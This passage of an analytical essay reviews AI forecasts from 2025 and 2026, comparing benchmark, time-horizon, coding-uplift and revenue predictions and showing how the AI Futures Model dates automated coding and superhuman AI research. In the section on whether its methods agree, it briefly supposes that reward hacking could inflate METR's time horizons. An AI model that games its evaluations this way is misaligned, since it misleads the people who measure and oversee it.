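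| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7B | $16B | $30.4B | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

Two benchmarks have a second starting value because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The median FrontierMath forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it, so the overall median was accurate partly by luck.

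Half of the respondents expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (Lifland, 2026) notes that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that such AI is on track for 2030. The likelihood ratio shows why that inference is weak. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts, for example on FrontierMath, but they were no more accurate than people who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance.

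The survey also included few skeptics, since 90% of respondents expected human-level AI by 2040. It mostly compared people who expected it within five years with those who expected it within fifteen. A model that does well on one of the five benchmarks also tends to do well on the others, so they aren't five independent tests.

Revenue separates the rival forecasts less than it seems to, because both implied nearly the same growth. The AI Futures Project points out that *AI 2027* came close on the leading company's revenue, while survey respondents were too low by a factor of two. But the two forecasts covered different companies and had different starting points. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Their median forecast implied growth of 3.4x. *AI 2027* forecast $18 billion for the end of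 2025, which implied growth of 3.3x from OpenAI's revenue of about $5.5 billion a year earlier.

The two forecasts therefore predicted almost the same revenue growth. OpenAI's revenue grew 3.6x, close to both predictions, and the three companies' combined revenue grew 4.8x because Anthropic's grew about tenfold. About half of the survey's error came from the old starting figure and the rest from underestimating growth. This result is evidence against the view that AI sales would disappoint, but it gives little reason to prefer *AI 2027* to the survey.

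### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%.

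That was a large miss, but the benchmark is noisy. One reader noted that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score means it solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in six. But the institute had also found experts and superforecasters too cautious on three older benchmarks, which makes luck a less convincing explanation.

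In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, starting from 1.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. (Naam's figure for the same model was four hours.)

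Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. The experts' median matched METR's trend since 2019, but their forecast was too low because the recent trend was much faster. Their longer forecast is harder to explain, because the median expert gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, which is only 1.2 doublings beyond 3.4 hours. Either they expected progress to slow to about one doubling every three years, or they answered the two questions without checking one against the other. Superforecasters put the eight-hour mark at 2028. If Naam's estimate of nine hours for OpenAI's models is right, AI passed eight hours in 2026.

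### Forecasts for 2026

Lifland and AI Digest ran a public survey in January 2026. Its questions covered benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift, which the 2025 survey had left out. Uplift is the most useful addition, because people who agree about benchmark scores often disagree about how much AI speeds up research. The survey closed on January 25, but its questions concern the state of AI at the end of 2026, so final scores won't be available until then.

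Manifold's public prediction market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* uses the survey's question about METR's trend, so forecasts on that question can already be compared. Traders gave a 53% chance to a doubling time under four months and 5% to one over seven months. The 3.6 months reported in November is close to the traders' median.

AI Futures Project staff did well in the 2025 survey. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 on the leaderboard, Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. They predicted fast progress in cybersecurity better than most, but Vollmer overestimated SWE-bench scores, and Larsen and Kokotajlo overestimated RE-Bench. Their rankings are a reason to take their one-year forecasts seriously, but are much weaker evidence about their forecasts of what happens after AI automates coding, which none of the questions covered.

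Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published her own forecasts in January 2026. The latest values come from earlier reports on METR's new tasks, Epoch's scores and the companies' revenue:

| Indicator | January 2026 | Cotra's median for December | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 4.8 hours | 24 hours | About 40 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | 154 | 169 | 167 in September |
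| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5B | $110B | About $118B without xAI |

By early March, she considered 24 hours clearly too low. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she guessed that the true year-end figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

The ECI and the time horizon give different impressions of the same models. Her ECI forecast almost exactly matched the existing trend of 15.5 points a year, and the best score is likely to finish slightly above it. By Naam's rule of thumb, a gain of 15 points corresponds to three doublings of the time horizon, which would raise it from 4.8 hours to about 38. Her ECI forecast therefore already implied a time horizon close to the reported 40 hours. Someone who checked only her time horizon forecast would conclude that progress was much faster than expected.

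### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. In autumn 2025, Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance. He proposed counting the prediction as false if AI clearly couldn't automate AI research, or most other remote work, by the start of July 2027.

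To test it sooner, Greenblatt worked out what 2026 would have to look like. He judged that reality in October 2025 had reached the scenario's June 2025, 27 months before AI of this kind appears in *AI 2027*. Anthropic's date left only 17 months, so he shortened the rest of the scenario to about 60% of its length. Redwood Research gives the resulting checkpoints:

| Date | Speedup of research engineers | Tasks AI usually completes inside the company |
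|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8x | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5x | Many months |
| December 2026 | Near-complete automation | Nearly all research engineering |

Greenblatt expected a speedup of 1.75x and nearly day-long tasks at the end of 2026. The rival forecasts differ enough to make a good test, if someone can measure the results.

The speedups are hard to use because, depending on the source, Anthropic's timetable was either failing or nearly on schedule. In April, Briefly's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) relayed Greenblatt's estimate that engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic had sped up by 1.4x at the start of the year and 1.6x by April. That was ahead of his own forecast and slightly behind the timetable's checkpoint. But Anthropic's employees reported a 4x coding uplift the same month, well beyond the June checkpoint. METR's November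 estimate implies a productivity gain of about 4.7x, close to the September checkpoint of 5x.

The data on task length are clearer. To be on track for Anthropic's prediction, AI should by September have been completing most engineering tasks that take people many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. OpenAI's tasks aren't all engineering, and Anthropic's models may be somewhat better, but neither difference could plausibly explain such a large gap. Unless AI improves far more abruptly than it has so far, Anthropic's prediction will fail.

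Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a nearer-term prediction that AI would write 90% of code by about September 2025. Greenblatt thought this hadn't come true, but he also considered it a poor test. Anthropic's employees reported being only 20% to 40% faster, even though AI probably already wrote most of the code they committed.

Greenblatt also wrote down in advance how he would respond to the results. If those for June 2026 had matched the checkpoints, he would have raised his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. Even if the results had fitted Anthropic's forecast perfectly, he would still have thought the forecast was probably wrong, because progress could have stalled between automated engineering and AI that matches Nobel Prize winners.

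### A skeptic's predictions for 2027

Skeptics' forecasts should be checked the same way, but few skeptics have made forecasts specific enough to check. Lunt (2025), a programmer, is an exception, having registered a list of predictions, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, in response to *AI 2027*. Lunt predicts that at the end of 2027 AI won't outperform most coders or AI researchers, won't substantially speed up software projects, and won't produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. Lunt also expects it to be widely acknowledged that language models have stopped improving much. Lunt reasons that these models are good at recall and step-by-step processing but bad at making new connections between ideas.

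The claim about a plateau looks wrong so far, since every broad measure of capability kept rising through 2026. The claim about scientific breakthroughs also looks doubtful. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, and formal proof checkers verified the results. Lunt could reply that those questions weren't important enough, but the agents were searching for proofs, so they didn't find them by accident.

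METR's rising time horizons don't count against Lunt, however, because the same list predicts that AI will stay on task much longer without supervision, especially on simple, well-specified work. Evidence that nobody knows how to align AI safely wouldn't favor Lunt much either, since *AI 2027* raises the same concern. Software development is the best test, because *AI 2027* has AI making games of 2025 quality in a month by July 2027, and Lunt explicitly predicts that this won't happen.

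Forecasts by named individuals make a poor sample of opinion. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor evaluated a collection of claims about 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI. One person had predicted a score of 75% on a difficult exam called Humanity's Last Exam, where the best model reached about 37%. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no system would complete more than four tasks from a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. As Taylor notes, people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make memorable predictions about the next year. Panels that ask everyone the same question avoid this problem, which may be why their errors on benchmarks were mostly underestimates.

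### The same number with different meanings

Forecasters can agree on the value of an indicator and still expect AGI many years apart. In autumn 2025, Greenblatt extended METR's time-horizon trend and forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would complete tasks that take humans three hours with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts forecast 3.4 hours. Greenblatt thought powerful AI was more likely than not within ten years, while the experts' median forecast for AGI was 2050. Both were about equally surprised when METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, so the result couldn't show which of them was right about AGI.

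The experts' median date for AGI is even later than 2050, because that figure assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. On the same assumption, they gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065. Without the assumption, the probability reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

Definitions explain some of the difference from the AI Futures Project's dates. The panel's AGI has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labor, and beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The question also asks when most panelists will agree that it exists, which adds a prediction about other people's opinions. But TED-AI, for which Kokotajlo's January median was December 2030, requires AI to match the very best experts, so definitions can't plausibly account for a gap of more than 20 years. Questions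 like the panel's are also easy to misreport, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out an error in how it had presented one.

Most of the gap probably comes from different views of what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Erdil can accept fast progress on benchmarks because he considers them a poor guide to how close AI is to doing people's jobs. Cotra made a similar point about her own predictions. By August, AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She did not automatically raise her probability of full research automation, because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and those tend to be easier for AI.

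Revenue is more likely to change Erdil's mind. In a prediction that Taylor collected, he gave about a 30% chance to AI automating all remote work within ten years, because the revenue trend leads there if it doesn't slow down. Revenue can't settle every dispute, though. FutureSearch helped produce the revenue forecast behind *AI 2027* but expected the superhuman coder later than *AI 2027* did, as FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows.

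Forecasters can find out which indicators matter to them by asking one another conditional questions. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, who predicted how AI would develop in several hypothetical situations. They also estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median estimates were 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters (METR, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, 2025).

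Suppose Ana gives AGI by 2035 a 60% chance if the time horizon reaches a month in 2027, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Ben's figures are 12% and 8%. If both give the month-long horizon a 50% chance, Ana starts at 40% and Ben at 10%. If the horizon then reaches a month, Ana moves to 60% and Ben to 12%, so the gap grows from 30 points to 48, even though neither has made a reasoning error. Another benchmark result won't bring them together, so they need an indicator for which Ben's two figures are also far apart, such as the share of a company's real research tasks that AI completes without help.

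## Turning indicators into a milestone date

To turn an indicator into a date, a forecaster needs its current value, its growth rate and the value it will have when the milestone arrives. If growth is steadily exponential, then

$$\text{months to milestone} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{value at milestone}}{\text{value now}}\right).$$

Researchers can measure an indicator's current value and recent growth rate, at least roughly. Its value at the milestone is a guess, because nobody has yet observed a company with an Automated Coder (AC). Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model estimated the AC's arrival date from the time horizon alone, so its dates depended heavily on one such guess. Lifland and colleagues then added coding uplift and revenue as separate ways to estimate the date.

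### Effective compute links the indicators to the calendar

The model projects how fast effective compute will grow, from both chips and better algorithms, and estimates how much of it an AC requires. It uses the three indicators as different ways to set that requirement, rather than extending each one directly into the future.

For example, suppose an indicator doubles whenever effective compute triples, and must double four more times before an AC arrives. The AC then needs 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that takes 23 months. If AI speeds up research enough to make it grow twentyfold a year, it takes 18 months. A chip shortage would slow the growth and delay the AC. A plain extrapolation of the indicator leaves out both possibilities.

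Each forecaster assigns weights to the three methods, and the model combines the methods' probability distributions. Uplift gets the most weight. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August post quoted a weight of 49.9% from Kokotajlo's version of the model.

The AI Futures Project prefers uplift for two reasons. It is easier to say how much uplift an AC would provide than what its time horizon would be or how much revenue its owner would earn. Uplift, measured as the gain above 1x, also seems to grow closer to exponentially with effective compute than the time horizon does, so the forecast depends less on how the curve bends. However, the time horizon is easier to measure than uplift. Revenue is the least direct measure of coding ability of the three.

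### Dating the AC from coding uplift

Kokotajlo's median estimates are that coding uplift was 2x in August 2026, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that uplift will be 20x when an AC arrives. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the method tracks uplift minus 1. That quantity has to rise from 1 to 19:

$$\log_2 19 \approx 4.25 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 4.25 \times 5 \approx 21 \text{ months}.$$

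Counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028, the date that the authors' own calculator shows. The other dates below apply the same formula to different inputs:

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | 3.5-month doubling | 5-month doubling | 8-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | March 2029 | April 2030 | July 2032 |
| 1.5x | February 2028 | October 2028 | February 2030 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
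| 4x | May 2027 | September 2027 | May 2028 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the lowest late-2025 result in METR's trial of AI tools, as something like a lower bound. Anthropic's employees reported the 4x figure in April. With a five-month doubling time, these two starting values give AC dates two and a half years apart. Changing the target matters much less. Using the full model's median of 32x uplift at the AC, instead of 20x, would add less than four months. The authors lowered the target to 20x because the model doesn't account for companies being able to use AI to finish coding tasks in less efficient ways than a human would.

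Kokotajlo's doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys. The reported speedup rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x grew from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. But the 4x came from users of Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Using the date when a model that good would have arrived if the trend had continued lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because Lifland and Greenblatt both thought growth was slower.

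The surveys are weaker evidence for the doubling time than they look, because they didn't cover comparable groups. The 1.25x figure was a median among 30 of the company's heaviest Claude Code users, while the 4x figure was a geometric mean from a later survey.

The authors also argue that exaggeration by employees wouldn't affect the doubling time unless they exaggerated more over time. That is true if people overstate the gain by a constant factor, but not if they overstate their total speed by a constant factor, which is the kind of error METR found in its early 2025 trial. If everyone overstated their speed by 1.2x, the true starting and ending values would be 1.04x and 3.33x, and the gain would have doubled almost six times instead of 3.6. If they overstated it by 1.5x, the true starting value would be below 1x and the doubling time couldn't be calculated. Growth rates for uplift minus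 1 are therefore unreliable when measured from a time when AI hardly helped.

### Why the full model gives an earlier date

The uplift version of the full model has a median date of October 2027, seven months earlier than the date from the simple calculation. Part of the difference comes from the shape of the model's automation curve.

Suppose AI does a share *f* of coding in almost no time, and people do the rest at their old speed. Then

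$$\text{uplift} = \frac{1}{1-f}, \qquad \text{uplift} - 1 = \frac{f}{1-f}.$$

An uplift of 2x means that AI does 50% of the coding, 4x means 75% and 20x means 95%. If the automated share *f* follows a logistic curve that levels off at 100%, then *f*/(1 − *f*), which equals uplift minus 1, doubles with every fixed increase in capability. Exponential growth in uplift minus 1 is therefore a natural assumption.

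In the AI Futures Model, the curve levels off at 105% by default. The authors chose a limit above 100% because they expect AI to be able to do every coding task eventually, and a curve that only approached 100% would always leave some for people. The higher limit makes the last few doublings faster. With Kokotajlo's inputs and the formula above, it shortens the forecast from 21 months to about 18. The rest of the difference probably comes from AI speeding up its own development, which the simple version leaves out.

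In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa built a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa keeps the 100% limit and assumes capability grows no faster than exponentially. In his model, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year at first, with 2.6x from more chips and 5x from better software. Raising the automated share from 50% to 73% requires a 4.5- to 67-fold increase in effective compute.

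Those assumptions imply that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 to 14 months, and nine months is around the middle of that range. At nine months per doubling, going from 2x to 20x would take until late 2029, a year and a half later than with Kokotajlo's five months. Kwa's median of 2032 is later because his date is for 99% automation of all AI research, which corresponds to an uplift of 100x. He doesn't put much weight on the exact date, since he spent only about 15 hours on the project. He also notes that nobody can properly test such a model on the years before 2025, when AI automated very little research.

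Both models therefore depend on how quickly uplift grows, which repeated surveys and trials could measure. If uplift minus 1 doubled every nine months, a true uplift of 2x in August 2026 would become 3.5x a year later. With a five-month doubling time, it would become 6.3x. Even imprecise surveys might distinguish those two values.

### Can uplift tell us when a company could do without programmers?

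A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that a large speedup doesn't mean AI can work alone. If AI makes a programmer 30 times faster but produces nothing without one, a company that dismissed its programmers would have no output. The reader wanted direct evidence of AI working without human coders. Someone replied in the comments that AI will take over coding gradually until it does all of it, so the speedup is a reasonable proxy for how much is left to automate.

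The objection is less serious because the definition of an AC compares a company without programmers to a company without AI. If uplift is 20x, programmers without AI would produce 5% of what the company produces now. AI without programmers only has to match that 5%, so it could qualify as an AC even if the company lost most of its output when the programmers left.

But uplift doesn't show whether AI alone would reach even 5%. Someone has to decide what the software should do, and a mistake there could waste all the later work. The same reader later suggested that managers might start asking AI directly well before uplift reached 32x, or that the best programmers might pass 32x before any manager was ready to do that. Having a manager try to finish a small project using AI and no programmers would be a good check on the 20x figure.

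Halstead raises the related possibility that AI's unreliable judgment and poor alignment could become the main obstacle to an AC. These problems already reduce uplift, so the current trend partly reflects them. But if judgment and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, uplift will grow more slowly as the easy gains run out.

### Dating the AC from the time horizon

METR measured Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3.1 hours, and in April Kokotajlo's median estimate was that an AC would need a horizon of one year. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so

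$$\log_2\left(\frac{2000}{3.1}\right) \approx 9.3 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 9.3 \times 4 \approx 37 \text{ months}.$$

Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, so steady growth would produce an AC in May 2029. Kokotajlo's forecasts were much earlier because he and his colleagues expect each doubling to be easier than the last. In April he forecast mid-2028, and in August he forecast November 2027.

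The AI Futures Project argued in December 2025 that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite. A steady exponential never becomes infinite, so growth has to become faster than exponential at some point. AI's contribution to research should also speed up the trend.

The effect on the date is large. This table compares steady four-month doublings with doublings that start at four months and get 10% shorter each time, a rate chosen only for illustration:

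| 80% horizon needed for an AC | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 5.8 | March 2028 | October 2027 |
| One working year | 9.3 | May 2029 | May 2028 |
| Three working years | 10.9 | November 2029 | July 2028 |
| 100 working years | 16.0 | August 2031 | December 2028 |

Raising the requirement from one month to 100 years delays the milestone date by only 14 months if doublings keep getting shorter, and by almost three and a half years if they don't.

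In the full model, the assumption matters even more. METR reports that changing the parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling gets could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. The gap is probably this large because chips and staff grow more slowly in the model's later years, so a requirement that isn't met early takes far longer to meet. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle this parameter.

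Recent data can't settle whether doubling times are steady or shortening either. Naam estimates that OpenAI's models had a horizon of about nine hours in autumn 2026, which is 1.5 doublings above Mythos Preview's. That gain would take 6.2 months with steady four-month doublings and 6.0 months with shortening ones. Telling the two trends apart would require several more doublings or far more precise measurements. The argument that the horizon must eventually become infinite doesn't establish when growth will become faster than exponential, and that could happen after an AC arrives.

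The required horizon is disputed because length captures little of what makes a task hard. In a Redwood Research essay in the spring, Greenblatt expected AI's 50% horizon on easy-to-verify software tasks to reach years or even decades by the end of 2026, but he put the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%. So in his view, a horizon of years on easy-to-verify tasks isn't enough to automate research. A requirement needs to specify the kind of task as well as its length, and the AI Futures Project isn't sure that any finite horizon would be enough.

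In April, Kokotajlo cut his own requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With four-month doublings, that brings the steady-growth date forward by more than six months. He also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, which brings the date forward by another 14 months over 9.3 doublings.

### Dating the AC from revenue

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project described a simple revenue forecast that starts at about $20 billion, grows 4.1x a year, and reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. An automated coder (AC) could arrive long before that, since automating the programming at one company doesn't require AI to do most of the world's work.

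The August version relates the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead of to the date. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and in the model, ECI rises by 15 points a year. If both trends continued, revenue would grow tenfold every year. The authors expect growth to slow, so their median estimates for current growth are between 5x and 7x a year. With ECI still rising by 15 points a year, revenue would then grow tenfold for every 18 to 21 ECI points.

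The relation fits the past year well. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $13 billion in August 2025, when GPT-5's ECI score was 150. It puts the best score a year later at 161. The fitted relation predicts that the leading company's revenue would grow by a factor of 10^(11/15), or 5.4x, over that year. It grew 5.2x, to the $68 billion implied by Anthropic's third-quarter results. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because You and Bye had most of this data when they estimated the relation.

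GPT-6 Astra is a better test of the relation between score and revenue. It raised the best score to 167 in September, which under the relation would correspond to annualized revenue of about $170 billion for the leading company. Estimates of OpenAI's annualized revenue that month were $50 billion to $70 billion. Customers need time to adopt a new model, so a shortfall in its first month is weak evidence against the relation, but a large gap in mid-2027 would count against it.

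The authors also have to guess how much revenue the leading company will have when an AC arrives. Kokotajlo said his three methods gave basically the same date. If revenue grows 6x a year from $68 billion, the AC would have to arrive at about $550 billion in revenue to match the uplift method's date of October 2027. With growth of 5x or 7x, it would have to arrive at about $450 billion or $660 billion, respectively.

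These levels are inferences from the dates, and the true level could easily be half or twice as high. The table shows how the date depends on the level and the growth rate, starting from $68 billion in mid-August 2026:

| Leader's annualized revenue at the AC | 6x a year | 4.6x a year | 2.25x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250B | May 2027 | June 2027 | March 2028 |
| $550B | October 2027 | December 2027 | March 2029 |
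| $1T | February 2028 | May 2028 | December 2029 |
| $2T | July 2028 | October 2028 | October 2030 |

The 4.6x column uses Anthropic's growth in the latest reported quarter, which was slightly below the authors' range. At that rate, the $550 billion date comes a little over two months later. The 2.25x column uses the 20–25% quarterly growth that FutureSearch expects from OpenAI in early 2027. If the leading company slowed that much, the date would come about 17 months later.

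The method ignores changes in competition, profit margins and the share of chips that serve customers, so a revenue slowdown of that size could have little to do with capability. The revenue method is most useful as a check on the other two, because a company can publish audited revenue every quarter but can't audit its employees' uplift.

### Turning relative pace into a date

The AI Futures Project also dates the AC by stretching the *AI 2027* scenario to match the observed pace. It counts from the start of April 2025 and treats the AC as arriving at the start of January 2027 in the scenario, 1.75 years later. At 75% of the scenario's pace,

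$$2025.25 + \frac{1.75}{0.75} \approx 2027.58,$$

which is about the beginning of August 2027. At 60%, the result is about the beginning of March 2028. These are the "mid-2027" and "early 2028" that Kokotajlo gives.

The choice of scenario month is debatable. The scenario's superhuman coder doesn't appear until March 2027. An AC is easier to build, so an earlier month is reasonable, but using March gives noticeably later dates:

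| Relative pace | AC in January 2027 of the scenario | AC in mid-March 2027 of the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | July 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | June 2027 |

In April, Kokotajlo wrote that a pace of 65% would mean an AC in 2028, which fits the March column better than the January one. The project may therefore have moved the scenario month between the two updates, which would make the August date about three months earlier with no change in the evidence.

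The calculation also assumes that real-world progress will continue at the same average pace. By mid-August 2026, it had covered about 12.4 months of the scenario. If it covered the remaining 8.6 months at the 87% pace of early 2026, the AC would arrive in June 2027 instead of August. In February, however, the AI Futures Project expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which would make the dates later.

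The group also applied the 65% pace to the year that the scenario puts between automated coding and superintelligence, which would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The pace so far is much weaker evidence about that period.

### The forecasts of April and August 2026

The forecasters' final dates combine these calculations with their own judgment:

| | Median at end of 2025 or in January 2026 | April 2026 median | August 2026 median | August 10%–90% range |
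|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027–April 2030 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027–October 2070 |
| Halstead | | | January 2029 | January 2027–January 2050 |

The April revision relied mostly on the time horizon. METR had published its enlarged task set, and new models had kept to the fast trend since 2024. Kokotajlo also mentioned that Claude Code had reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release, and that some AI company researchers he respected still expected automated research sooner than he did. He gave their views a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies expected an AC by 2029, he would have a good reason to doubt it would arrive by then.

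In August, Kokotajlo moved the model's combined date for the AC one month earlier to allow for the scenario's 75% pace. He also narrowed his range slightly because the methods agreed. Lifland set his dates later than the model's, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. He had done the same in 2025, choosing 2030 for the superhuman coder when the group's earlier model gave December 2028, and he now thinks that was right. He also worries that training data could run short. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%.

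### Does agreement between the methods add confidence?

Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, the time horizon and revenue gave nearly the same date for the AC, and took this as some reason for more confidence. He had guessed the inputs without working out in his head what dates they would give. The scenario's pace then gave a similar date.

The indicators' agreement makes it less likely that the date results from a mistake in one of them. If reward hacking had greatly inflated METR's horizons, for example, the horizon method would probably have given a much earlier date than the revenue method, because cheating on tests can't raise revenue.

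But the methods aren't independent, because they use the same projection of effective compute. If a chip shortage slows AI progress, all three dates will be too early. In August, the AI Futures Project corrected an old shortcut in the model that ignored AI's contribution to today's progress. As AI's contribution grew, the shortcut would have made the model's dates too early. An error like this can affect every indicator that the model ties to effective compute, and comparing the methods wouldn't reveal it.

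Suppose each method's date has a typical error of 12 months. Averaging three methods would reduce that to about seven months if their errors were independent, but only to about 11 months if the errors had a correlation of 0.7. The 0.7 is invented, but a high correlation is likely because the methods share a compute projection and a forecaster.

Kokotajlo also chose the inputs that nobody can measure, including the required horizon and the revenue level. Someone who already expects an AC soon will probably find a one-year horizon or $550 billion more plausible than a 100-year horizon or $2 trillion. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift estimates.

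The agreement also depends on the shared assumption that growth will accelerate. With Kokotajlo's inputs and steady growth, uplift gives May 2028 and the time horizon gives May 2029. The scenario's pace gives August 2027, but the scenario already includes an acceleration. The full model brings the uplift and horizon dates closer together by making later doublings faster.

The forecasters' dates differ far more than the dates Kokotajlo gets from his different methods. His median for the AC is more than two years before Lifland's, although both use the same model and data. Some of that gap comes from Lifland's adjustments for mistakes and data shortages, but the gap still suggests that the choice of forecaster matters more than the choice of indicator. A better test would have different people set the inputs for each method without seeing the others' dates. If someone who knew only the revenue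 data and someone who knew only the uplift data both arrived at late 2027, their agreement would be much stronger evidence than agreement among one forecaster's methods.

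## Revising a forecast when an indicator surprises it

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines had shortened only slightly and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, METR's assessment of Anthropic implied an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7x. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%.

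The group published a revision on November 10. Every author now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Their estimates of the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Lifland's median for a SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi. METR's report was the biggest reason, though other evidence contributed.

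A surprising indicator reading can mean that the model was wrong, the measurement was wrong, or something unlikely happened. How much a forecaster should revise the forecast depends on which explanation is most plausible.

### Filtering the simulations

The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different values for its uncertain inputs, such as how quickly AI's research taste improves. Each simulation produces an AI-attributable acceleration for every month and a date for the SAR. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues left the model unchanged and kept only the simulations that matched METR's figure. The median SAR date in those simulations was February 2027.

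These invented histories show how filtering works. In the real model, slow histories like A and B are far more common.

| History | Acceleration in May 2026 | Acceleration in November 2026 | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.05x | 1.15x | 2033 |
| B | 1.1x | 1.25x | 2030 |
| C | 1.05x | 1.7x | December 2026 |
| D | 1.1x | 1.7x | January 2027 |
| E | 1.1x | 1.7x | March 2027 |
| F | 1.2x | 1.7x | June 2027 |
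| G | 1.2x | 1.7x | September 2027 |

Requiring 1.7x in November removes A and B, and the median of the rest is March 2027. Also requiring 1.2x in May leaves only F and G, which have later dates.

Lifland and colleagues found the same effect when they added a value of 1.2x for May 2026. A rise from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is fast, but most simulated histories that reach 1.7x by November rise even faster and continue to do so afterwards. Adding the May value fixes the slope of the curve as well as its height, which the November value alone already fixes.

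Filtering simulations on an unlikely result leaves few to work with. If the model ran 10,000 simulations, fewer than 400 would reach 1.7x in time, and the May condition would remove many of those.

A more serious problem is that the remaining histories can account for the acceleration only through factors included in the model. In the median history, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's pretraining researchers crediting people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. If AI's taste was lower, the filter kept histories that match the acceleration for the wrong reason, and the February 2027 forecast is probably too early.

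### The simpler extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues also used several simpler methods:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model, 1.7x in November | February 2027 |
| Linear growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
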